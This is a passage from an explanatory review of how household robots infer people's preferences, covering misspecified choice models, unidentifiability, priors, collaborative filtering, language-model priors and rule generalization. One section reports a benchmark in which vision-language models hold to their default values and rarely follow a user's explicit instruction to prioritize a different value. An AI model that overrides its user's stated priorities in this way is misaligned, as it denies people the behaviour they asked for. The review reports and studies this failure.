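If the robot needs the full ranking of courses of action, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong value of β. With unlimited data and no limit on the size of the rewards, a wrong β only multiplies all the rewards by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. A wrong β badly distorted the inference about the far apple because the robot had only one observation and a fixed set of values for the fruit. If a robot assumes people always take a best action, Skalse and Abate find no mismatch between that assumption and their actual behaviour that is certain to leave the inferred ranking correct.

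All three models are very sensitive to errors about the discount factor γ or about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for opposite rankings. They prove that even a tiny error of either kind can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. They find the result for γ surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily when training agents.

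Small errors in the record of behaviour can also have large effects on this scale. Someone who takes the apple 51% of the time and someone who takes the pear 51% of the time have opposite preferences, and a few missed observations could make a robot confuse them. But the scale ignores how strongly people feel, and a person so close to indifference would hardly notice the mistake.

These proofs show what could happen, but not how often it does. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which the wrong choice model led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but a more realistic model reduced them. Skalse and Abate conclude that it will never be realistic to remove every mismatch between the model and real behaviour, and that researchers should check inferred rewards carefully and combine them with other sources of information.

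### People who are mistaken or inconsistent

Including people's common mistakes can make the choice model more realistic. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman do this for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. Their model keeps the exponential rule but applies it to the world as the person believes it to be. The observer then estimates the person's beliefs and preferences together.

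A resident walks across the kitchen to the biscuit cupboard, finds it empty, and comes back to take an apple from a bowl that was beside her when she started. The robot already knew that the biscuits had run out. It gives equal prior probabilities to her preferring biscuits, preferring apples and being indifferent, and a probability of one half to her expecting biscuits in the cupboard. As in the earlier fruit example, a preferred food is worth 2 points and anything else 0, the walk subtracts 2 points, and β is 1.

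If she expects biscuits, the walk has a probability of 0.50 if she prefers them, 0.12 if she is indifferent and 0.02 if she prefers apples. If she knows that the cupboard is empty, the walk is a pure waste of 2 points whatever she prefers, so its probability is 0.12 in all three cases. Bayes' rule gives these posterior probabilities:

| What she prefers | She expected biscuits | She knew there were none | Total |
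|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Apples | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The robot infers that she probably wanted biscuits, although she ate an apple. It also raises its probability that she had a false belief from 0.50 to 0.64. If it were certain that she expected biscuits, its probability that she prefers them would be 0.78. If it were certain that she knew the truth, the walk would give no evidence about her preference. A robot that recorded only that she ate the apple, and assumed that biscuits were available across the room, would instead infer that she probably prefers apples.

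In the model of Evans and colleagues, the inconsistent plans come from hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Someone with k at 1 per day takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but changes their mind when the thirtieth day arrives. Only some people foresee such reversals and avoid the temptation.

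The researchers compared the model with human judgments about a walker in a small grid town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one scene, the walker sets off towards the café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. In another, the walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids that shop. When 120 people were told that the walker knew the town and had favoured the café before, they rated explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest.

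Other participants didn't know what the walker knew. In the scene with the detour, where the noodle shop was closed, some of them suggested that the walker had been heading for noodles and settled for the café, much like the resident with her apple. In both scenes, the model agreed with people about which three of the four categories of explanation were the most likely.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw the walker end up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the detour. Counting visits would favour doughnuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so, with a margin of error of 7 points. An even split falls within that margin, so the result is evidence that people do more than count visits, but not that they lean towards the café. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a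 priority for later work.

People also make planning mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models a person who thinks only a few steps ahead and sometimes does something they didn't intend. In one of its puzzles, a character wants a red gem behind two locked doors but uses the only key within reach on the first. Participants recognised the goal as soon as that door opened, even though the character could no longer reach the gem. An inference model that assumed Boltzmann rationality instead shifted probability towards a yellow gem, because it was the only one the character could get without keys.

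Across 16 such scenes, the judgments of the model that included planning mistakes correlated 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people. Simpler models did slightly better when the character had only taken a false step. The experiment concerned immediate goals, but a similar error could affect inferences about preferences. For example, a resident who starts a cake, finds she has no eggs and makes toast instead has not shown that she prefers toast.

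Researchers have to specify each kind of mistake in advance. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains odd behaviour by imperfect memory, but acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for real people. It also assumes that both the person and the observer know how the world works, so it would cover a resident who forgot that the biscuits had run out but not one who misunderstands the oven. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions a method by Gong and Zhang that handles such misunderstandings by inferring both people's rewards and what they believe their actions lead to. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies biased users of AI systems, raises the more basic question of whether behaviour can reveal a person's bias at all.

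### Preferences and irrationality cannot be separated by behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't infer a person's preferences from behaviour without making further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes every bias and weakness. They then suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so the only remaining task is to split the behaviour into a reward function and a planner.

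Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's behaviour, because the planner can ignore the rewards and do what the person does. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any preference. Observing different scenes helped with the drying rack, but it doesn't help here, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows how the person acts in every scene. An agent that acts on one of these reward functions can't rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible.

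When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that several absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. The table applies these explanations to a resident who keeps a tidy kitchen but often leaves pans in the sink overnight.

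| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts | What a robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A clean kitchen | Fairly well, but she is often too tired to wash the pans | Wash the pans |
| No preferences | Nothing | She does what she does for no reason | Anything |
| Perfectly rational | Exactly what she does at each moment | She never makes a mistake | Leave the pans |
| Perfectly self-defeating | The opposite of whatever she does | She always picks a worst option | Undo everything she does |
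| Sensible, reversed | A dirty kitchen | Badly, but she sometimes manages to leave the pans | Dirty the plates |

Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a program that just describes that behaviour. The "no preferences", "perfectly rational" and "perfectly self-defeating" explanations add little to that program. The perfectly rational one, for instance, only adds a rule that gives one point for whatever she would do and none for anything else. The reversed explanation is the sensible one with a minus sign in front of both the rewards and the planner, so it is about as simple as the sensible one.

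The sensible explanation needs much more detail, because it has to state how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's irrationality would have to include such differences. An observer that favours short programs will therefore tend to choose the absurd explanations.

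This last step is a conjecture, but the results about the absurd explanations are proven, assuming a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only by building the answer into it. Measuring simplicity differently doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't rule out the absurd explanations. Requiring the reward function and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the simplest of them, but not a mixture that treats the resident as perfectly rational in some situations and as having no preferences in the others. Even if the conjecture is false, an observer that relies on simplicity still can't tell the sensible explanation from its reverse.

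People judge what others want and when others are being foolish every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which preferences are likely and what counts as approximately rational. A robot's designers could build in such assumptions too. For example, assuming that people are better at getting what they want than at avoiding it immediately rules out the self-defeating and reversed explanations. The exponential rule makes an assumption of this type whenever β is positive.

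Under this reply, the observer still has to bring the assumptions to the behaviour and can't derive them from it. If an assumption is wrong, behaviour alone may never show it. People also don't fully agree on these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. Widely shared assumptions can be wrong as well, since people seem to overestimate how rational others are.

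Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he does. Her choice is the same in both cases, but an observer who could read and interpret the steps of her reasoning could tell them apart. A household robot can't do that. It can ask the person, but her answer is also behaviour, and to use it the robot has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

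What a robot infers about a resident's preferences depends on what it assumes about how people act on them. Suppose she leaves the pans unwashed on weeknights and washes them on Saturdays. If the robot assumes that people act closer to their preferences when they are rested, it will conclude that she would welcome help during the week. If it assumes that people generally do what they want, it will conclude that she likes to leave the pans on weeknights. Both conclusions fit every night it has observed.

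## What the agent assumes before it has seen the user

When a robot has seen only two or three actions, its prior can decide the answer.

Suppose 80% of households keep their eggs in the fridge, and a resident has twice put hers in the pantry. A robot can combine the two facts by treating its prior as a number of imaginary earlier observations:

P(the next eggs go in the fridge) = (0.8 × w + times seen in the fridge) ÷ (w + all times seen)

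Here w, the weight of the prior, is the number of real observations the prior counts as. With a weight of 10, the prior counts as eight boxes of eggs in the fridge and two in the pantry. After the two pantry sightings, the robot still predicts the fridge, with a probability of 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. With a weight of 1, the probability falls to 0.8 ÷ 3, or 0.27, and the robot predicts the pantry. The table shows the probability of the fridge if the resident keeps using the pantry every time.

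| Times seen in the pantry | Prior worth 1 observation | Prior worth 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The resident might have to move her eggs back to the pantry seven times before a robot with the heavier prior stopped predicting that they belong in the fridge. A robot with the lighter prior would change its prediction after seeing a single box left out for baking.

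The right weight depends on how much households differ, which the 80% figure doesn't show. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the share of eggs that each household keeps in the fridge follows a beta distribution (unrelated to the β of the choice model). A weight of 1 then implies that more than six in ten households put at least 90% of their eggs in one place, while a weight of 10 implies that fewer than a quarter do. Most people probably have one place for eggs, so a low weight seems right here. To set the weight from data, a designer needs repeated observations from each of many homes.

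### Learning from similar users

A robot can often do better than the average household by starting from people who resemble the resident. Online shops do this with collaborative filtering, which recommends products that customers with similar tastes liked. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied the method to shelves. Because every home has different shelves, they predicted which objects a person would keep together instead of where each one goes. A rating of 1 means that the person wants two objects on the same shelf, and 0 means that they want them apart. A robot can read some of these ratings directly off the resident's shelves and predict the rest:

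rating = overall average + adjustment for the pair + adjustment for the user + match between pair and user

The adjustment for the pair captures conventions, such as keeping salt with pepper. The adjustment for the user captures whether this person tends to group things more than others do. To calculate the match between a user and a pair, the method describes each by three numbers, multiplies each of the user's numbers by the pair's corresponding number, and adds up the products. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, without anyone having to define what they mean. Pairs that people treat alike end up with similar numbers. For example, the numbers for coffee and honey were close to those for tea and sugar.

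In an invented example, the prediction starts at the overall average of 0.4. It rises by 0.3 for coffee and tea because most people group them, then falls by 0.1 because this user likes things spread out, which gives 0.6. If she also tends to group things by when she uses them, the match between that habit and this pair might add 0.2 and raise the prediction to 0.8.

The prior is a penalty on large adjustments and large taste numbers. When the robot has no ratings from a user, that user's numbers are all zero, so it predicts the average for the pair. Each known rating then moves the prediction away from that average, but by less when the penalty is larger.

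Abdo and colleagues collected 37,597 ratings from 1,284 people, who said "yes", "no" or "maybe" to keeping pairs of groceries on one shelf. With 20 answers from a new person, their method reached an F-score of 0.63 on that person's other answers, compared with 0.45 for predicting the average rating. (The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) With 12 answers, it predicted 65% of the rest exactly, compared with 50% when using the average. Both approaches predicted "yes" for a "no" or the reverse less than 3% of the time, so the gain came almost entirely from distinguishing firm answers from "maybe".

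The researchers then had 15 other people arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves. They removed some of the objects in simulation and used the method to put them back. It chose the wrong shelf 19% of the time with one object missing and 41% of the time with ten missing. Using the average user's ratings instead gave error rates of 36% and 54%. But when 12 objects were missing and only five remained on the shelves, the average did better than the personal estimate, probably because the method gave its prior too little weight and moved too far from the average on too little evidence.

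The task is hard for people too. Another 15 participants, completing strangers' shelves, misplaced 7% of the objects when they had two to place and 33% when they had ten. A real robot chose the right shelf for 82% of objects when it had two to put away and 15 were already on the shelves as evidence.

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) extended the idea from shelves to exact positions, such as where the fork lies on a dining table. Its graph neural network, NeatNet, represents a scene as a set of objects and learns which relations between them matter. One half of the network compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, the user vector, and the other half uses that vector to predict where the person would put each object in a given set. Because the vector is short, the network has to use it for tastes that affect many objects at once. In a plot of the dining-table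 vectors, left-handed and right-handed users formed separate clusters.

NeatNet's prior is a bell curve centred on zero for each number in the user vector, and training penalises deviations from it. Kapelyukh and Johns used a smaller penalty for the dining table and the office desk than for scenes of coloured blocks, so that the network could tailor those arrangements more closely to each person.

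The network was trained on arrangements that 67 people made in a 3D simulator and tested on those of another eight. In one test, the network was given a person's tabletop with one object missing and had to place that object. The table compares the network's average error with the average error from putting the object at its mean position among the training users.

| Object | Average position | NeatNet |
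|---|---|---|
| Fork | 15.1 cm | 1.2 cm |
| Knife | 13.5 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Cup | 11.4 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Plate | 1.6 cm | 2.0 cm |

A prior that averages over different kinds of people can be wrong for all of them. The average fork position, for example, was probably somewhere between the left-handed and right-handed settings, where hardly anyone puts a fork. Personalizing the plate's position, by contrast, didn't help, because nearly everyone puts the plate in the same place.

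In another test, NeatNet rebuilt scenes that the test users had already arranged, and the users rated the results for tidiness from 0 to 10. They gave NeatNet's versions 8.8 on average and exact copies of their own arrangements 8.5. The difference is small and there were only eight raters, but it probably arose because people place things a little carelessly and the network corrected this using what it had learned from others. So a prior can be a better guide to what a person likes than their own behaviour, but it could also undo something they did on purpose.

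### The common sense of language models

Language models have learned from much text about where people keep things, so they can supply a prior without a survey. *LLM-GROP* (2025) describes a robot that uses a language model to set tables, for example to work out that the fork goes to the left of the plate. People rated its table settings higher than those of earlier methods.

This knowledge gets weaker as the question becomes more specific. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) had two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, generate layouts for bedrooms, offices and other rooms, then used the layouts to guide a search for an object in real rooms. The generated layouts saved searching 1.5% to 7.7% of the room's area, compared with a search that treated every position as equally likely. That was 10% to 32% of what a prior built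 from real rooms saved, or 29% to 58% after smoothing both priors. The models matched objects to the right rooms, but their layouts didn't reproduce how close furniture stands to the walls in different types of room. Miura recommends language models for linking objects to rooms, but not for exact positions when real layouts are available.

Even a perfect description of the average home would miss people's quirks. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, give the example of someone who keeps things in plain sight because they forget whatever they can't see. Their system trains a small model on each user's past arrangements alone and uses a language model only for objects the small model is uncertain about, so common sense only fills gaps in the evidence. But a language model also generated the simulated users in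 their new dataset, from ten profiles such as "Cluttercore", and nobody checked them against real people, so the dataset can't show whether the system copes with quirks that a language model wouldn't generate.

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) used arrangements made by 72 people. Its method gave a language model the user's earlier arrangements and the current, half-finished one. In all three types of environment, 108 online raters ranked the method among the top two. It struggled in crowded scenes, which suggests that more evidence about a user helps only if the model can combine it well.

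A language model also has no setting for the weight of its prior. Li, Wu and colleagues measured this weight with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026). They gave models information about a coin, added 16 new tosses and recorded how far the models' estimates moved. From this they calculated how many tosses the original information was equivalent to, using the same kind of formula as in the egg example.

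In one condition, researchers told six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters what a source had reported about the coin's chance of landing heads. This resembles telling a household robot that 80% of homes keep eggs in the fridge. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, one model didn't revise the reported figure. The others gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 observed tosses. If the same weights applied to the eggs, two sightings in the pantry would lower the probability of the fridge from 0.80 to 0.68 with the lowest weight and to 0.79 with the highest. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, which should imply the same probability, the model that hadn't revised the figure gave the report as much weight as 54 tosses.

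The form of the evidence had a similar effect. Nine models of up to 397 billion parameters weighed 64 past tosses as if there had been 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them one by one, and as if there had been 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. A robot that saves memory by replacing its record of a resident's actions with a summary may therefore give those actions too much or too little weight.

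Writing out the counts largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned in text before answering, they treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Two proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the list. Evidence from a kitchen is less clear-cut than coin tosses, and a model may not know what to count. *BED-LLM* (2025), which studies how language models choose questions, found that just putting a person's earlier answers in the prompt often left the model with beliefs that contradicted those answers. A designer who needs a particular weight can do the counting in ordinary software and use the language model only for the starting figure.

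### Personality, and when to use it

A robot could also start from what it knows about the resident's personality. Li and Du's PerSim, a system that helps a robot search for mislaid objects, uses the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A ten-item questionnaire measures these traits, so the robot can have a prior specific to the resident before it has watched them do anything.

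They asked 200 people where they keep 15 everyday objects and how fixed each object's place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). The average answer is the object's rigidity. PerSim uses it to mix two sets of probabilities for the room an object is in:

P(room) = α × P(room, given the resident's traits) + (1 − α) × P(room, for people in general)

α = (4.3 − rigidity) ÷ 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

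For an object with a rigidity of 4.3 or more, such as a toothbrush, α is 0 and the robot searches where people in general keep it. At 3.8 or less, as for a charger, α is 1 and the robot relies on the resident's traits. At 4.05 it gives both equal weight. If 70% of people keep such an object in the kitchen but the trait model gives 40%, the robot uses the average, 55%. Before running the tests, Li and Du set the two limits at natural gaps in the survey answers.

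Few datasets record where people leave things from day to day, so the researchers trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the survey and had it generate two weeks of movements in five simulated homes for 16 personality profiles. They trained the trait model on this generated data. The table shows how often the first guess from each prior was the right room, and how much search effort changed compared with using the population prior alone. Search effort combines the number of rooms visited with a penalty for checking near the wrong objects within the room.

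| Rigidity | Right room, population | Right room, traits | Change in cost, traits only | Change in cost, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 or more | 78.4% | 78.0% | −4.1% | −3.7% |
| Between 3.8 and 4.3 | 52.1% | 54.3% | −5.5% | −6.4% |
| 3.8 or less | 47.8% | 61.0% | −11.6% | −12.0% |

Personality traits helped most where places varied most. Using them selectively cut the cost by 7.8% overall, only slightly more than the 7.3% from using them for everything. The simulated residents behaved as a language model predicted people with their personalities would, so the results partly measure how closely that model links personality to tidiness.

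Li and Du checked this with the same 200 people. Participants rated the simulated movements 3.85 out of 5 for plausibility, above Li and Du's preset pass mark of 3.5. In the blinded comparisons of search plans, excluding ties, they preferred the trait-based plan to the population plan 28.4% of the time for the most rigid objects and 36.3% for the least rigid. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but participants still preferred the population plan in nearly two-thirds of comparisons for the least rigid objects, where personalizing should help most. Li and Du reply that they claim only that personalizing becomes more useful as rigidity falls, which is fair, but these results give little reason to set α to 1 for any object.

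Rigidity may also be the wrong measure for some objects. The survey asked how fixed an object's place is, but a place can be fixed within each home and still differ between homes. Someone who always keeps eggs in the pantry would say that eggs have a fixed place. If most people answered like that, PerSim would search where the majority keep eggs, even though one look in this resident's pantry would be a reliable guide to where they keep theirs. For the 15 objects in the study, a fixed place mostly meant a similar place across homes, since the population prior was right far more often for rigid objects. The formula also has no term for what the robot has seen the resident do, so it can provide a starting point, but the robot would need something like the egg formula to learn from there.

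### When the default resists instructions

A prior does little harm if the robot gives it up when it should. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests a similar ability in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Its benchmark has 8,707 generated images of household scenes and 59,612 possible robot actions, about seven per scene. Each action in a scene prioritizes a different consideration. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her.

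*RobotValues* first asked ten models of a kind used in robotics to choose the most appropriate action. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they often passed over actions that protected privacy or sensitive information. *RobotValues* then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched the model's default choice, the models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted with the default, they did so only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time, and six of the ten did worse than random choice, which would have been right about 20% of the time. An earlier version, with only two actions per scene, reported that models "sometimes" failed to override their defaults.

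The models failed partly because they didn't always recognise which value an action served. But even when they did, they followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the benchmark, its accuracy on conflicting instructions in new scenes rose from 18% to 78%, so the failure isn't built into this type of model. The models with a stated size had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models.

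The benchmark doesn't test whether models can infer a preference, because it states the value and shows no past behaviour. Its values are also broader than a liking for eggs at room temperature, and a model may reasonably hold on to safety more firmly than to an assumption about where eggs are kept. Still, a model that keeps to its default after a direct instruction may well do so after watching the user make two trips to the pantry without explanation. Researchers could test this as Li and colleagues did with coins, by showing a model one observation of eggs in the pantry after another and counting how many it takes before the model stops predicting the fridge.

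## Extending a few placements to new objects and rooms

A robot that has learned where someone keeps apples will soon have to put away something it has never seen that person handle. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues work through one of their benchmark cases, in which a person keeps fruit on the bed. The model receives three demonstrations, each from a different simulated home.

| Demonstration | Placed on the bed | Placed elsewhere |
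|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orange, apple | DVD on the table |
| 2 | Banana, orange | Club sandwich on the countertop |
| 3 | Strawberry | Pen on the table, textbook in the bookshelf |

The model then has to put away a grape, a pencil and a banana in the first home. GPT-4.1, working from written logs, put the grape and the banana on the bed and left the pencil alone. Llama 3, also using logs, put all three on the bed. GPT-4V, working from video, placed the grape correctly and then stopped. LLaVA-NeXT, also using video, took the grape to the bed without putting it down, then picked up the pencil and the banana but placed neither. All four models are old, and newer ones identify more of the benchmark's preferences correctly.

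Xu and colleagues would have put the pencil on the table with the pen, so even GPT-4.1's answer was incomplete. Llama 3's answer is hard to explain by any sensible rule. "Everything goes on the bed" contradicts four of the nine placements, so the model may have repeated the most common action.

The sandwich is the most useful item in the demonstrations because without it, "food goes on the bed" would fit every placement as well as "fruit goes on the bed" does. Even with it, the person might keep all sweet food there, or all raw food. These rules all put grapes and bananas on the bed, but they differ on a carrot or a slice of cake. The benchmark avoids much of this difficulty because the prompt lists all the possible preferences and asks the model to choose one. In a real home, the robot has to work out which rules to consider and how broad they should be.

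### How broad a rule to infer

In an invented example, a home contains 20 kinds of food, 10 of which are fruit. The robot has seen three pieces of fruit go on the bed and hasn't seen where any other food goes. It considers only two rules, "fruit goes on the bed" and "food goes on the bed", and initially treats them as equally likely.

Suppose the person chose the three examples from the things that belong on the bed, as someone might when teaching the robot. If every food is equally likely to come up, the probability of the examples is:

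P(examples | rule) = (1 ÷ number of things the rule covers)^(number of examples)

The probability of the examples under a rule is zero if any of them breaks it. For "fruit" it is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000, and for "food" it is (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. The examples therefore favour "fruit" by 8 to 1, giving "fruit" a posterior probability of 0.89. If all food belonged on the bed, picking fruit three times in a row would be quite a coincidence. Psychologists call this preference for the narrower rule the size principle.

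The result changes if the person was just tidying up whatever lay on the floor. In that case, the rule determined where the objects went but not which objects the robot saw. Both rules predict that fruit will go on the bed, so the examples give the robot no reason to prefer either one.

The robot can predict whether a loaf of bread goes on the bed without committing to one rule. It adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that would put bread there, which in this example is only the "food" rule.

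| Pieces of fruit seen on the bed | P(bread goes on the bed) if the person chose the examples to fit the rule | P(bread goes on the bed) if the person tidied whatever was there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

A sandwich on the countertop rules out "food" as the category that goes on the bed under either assumption. A robot watching someone tidy therefore learns most about the limits of a rule from the objects that go somewhere else, and it would lose this evidence if it recorded only what ended up on the bed.

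Often, the person will have chosen only some of the examples deliberately. Suppose they chose one in five deliberately and the rest at random from 100 household objects. Each fruit then has a probability of 0.2 ÷ 10 + 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.028 under "fruit" and 0.2 ÷ 20 + 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.018 under "food". Three fruit examples now favour "fruit" over "food" by 3.8 to 1.

The variety of the examples matters too. If 3 of the 10 fruits are citrus and the person deliberately shows three citrus fruits, the examples favour "citrus" over "fruit" by 37 to 1. Adding one apple would rule out "citrus". The orange, apple, banana and strawberry in the demonstrations are therefore better evidence for a rule about all fruit than five oranges would be.

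The size principle comes from Bayesian models of generalization by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and others. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested whether people follow it. They followed it more often when it was explicit that the examples came from the category in question, but still not consistently. This could cause trouble when people teach robots, because someone who shows a robot three pieces of fruit may not expect it to conclude that bread belongs elsewhere.

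### Putting the rule into words

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to infer such rules for a real robot. The user typed a few examples, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarized them as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then used only this rule to place new items, so a beige shirt went in the drawer and black socks in the closet.

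When the model had to place the new items directly from the examples, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, just as it had without examples. The example of the user's yellow shirt in the drawer apparently didn't change the model's default.

Wu and colleagues compared several methods on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five places to put things, with two examples and two new objects for each place.

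| How the method placed a new object | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model, no examples | 45.6% |
| With the closest example in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of how words relate | 67.5% |
| Language model, examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| With the example whose name was most similar according to CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 83.7% |
| Language model, its own summary | 91.2% |
| Language model, a person's summary | 97.5% |

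A fixed measure of similarity can't adapt to what a particular user sorts by. WordNet's accuracy fell to 59.8% when the user sorted by an attribute such as plastic or metal, because it mainly groups things by category. The model's summaries reached 85.6% in those cases, their lowest score for any kind of sorting.

The summaries could also be too narrow. Wu and colleagues mainly used a version of GPT-3, and found that older versions tended to list the example objects instead of stating a general rule. One older version placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of the new ones. The main model was almost equally accurate on both, but it still misplaced about 8% of the objects whose places the user had just given. A robot could avoid those errors by keeping the original examples and using the rule only for new objects.

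In tests, the real robot put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. For every object that the overhead camera located, the language model chose the right place for the category it was given, so the failures came from seeing and handling the objects. The summary also made recognition easier. The image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among the summary's categories, such as "clothing", but 70.7% of the time when choosing among the names of all the objects in the scenario.

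These tests suited the method because each scenario followed a sorting scheme that a short sentence could describe. The user also gave two examples for every possible place, whereas someone going about their day may never show the robot what goes in many of the cupboards.

### Which similarities matter

A summary of where objects were placed can still miss the reason for placing them there. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has seen someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. At the next class it finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The toothbrush has a similar name to the paintbrush and the scrubber has a similar shape, but only the clay is useful for art.

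GIFT first learns a reward function from demonstrations, using features such as the distance between the robot's hand and each object. A language model then compares the demonstrations with other movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and describes the intention that would explain the difference. When the robot encounters a new object, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intention. Without changing the reward function, the robot treats a relevant object as the matching object from training (clay counts as a paintbrush, for example) and an irrelevant one as a distractor.

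The researchers tested this with more than 50 new objects in four simulated tasks, where each method had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT did about 20% better than the next best method at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and about 7% better at carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by description, or by prompting a language model without the intention. Without the intention, the language model often misclassified relevant objects as distractors. On a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay.

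It is still hard to choose how broad a rule should be. Packing a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the broader intention includes clay. Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path shows that the person went out of their way for the paintbrush, but not whether they would have left the clay behind. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose too broad or too narrow an intention, and that GIFT can't yet express uncertainty about its choice. They defined the correct intention themselves in the simulations, but with a real user the robot might have to ask what the person intended.

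### Reasons that apply in another room

"Fruit goes on the bed" gives no guidance in a kitchen. A robot that knew the reason for the habit, such as wanting a snack within reach while reading, could look for an equivalent place. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, propose four reasons that people may weigh differently:

score of an arrangement = w₁ × practicality + w₂ × convenience + w₃ × coherence + w₄ × common sense

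Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w₁ to w₄ describe the person. What counts as convenient changes from room to room, but the weights can stay the same.

To test the idea, the researchers had 63 people arrange objects in a simulated kitchen and living room. Participants then rated their satisfaction and how strongly they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". Their answers fell into four groups that broadly matched the proposed reasons. The table's last column shows how much the odds of higher satisfaction rose when a participant's rating for a reason was one standard deviation higher.

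| Reason | What it means | Odds of higher satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | Things go where they fit the layout of the room | × 3.0 |
| Habitual convenience | Things in frequent use are easy to reach | × 1.9 |
| Semantic coherence | Things used together stay together | × 3.1 |
| Commonsense appropriateness | Things go where most people would expect them | × 1.6, not statistically significant |

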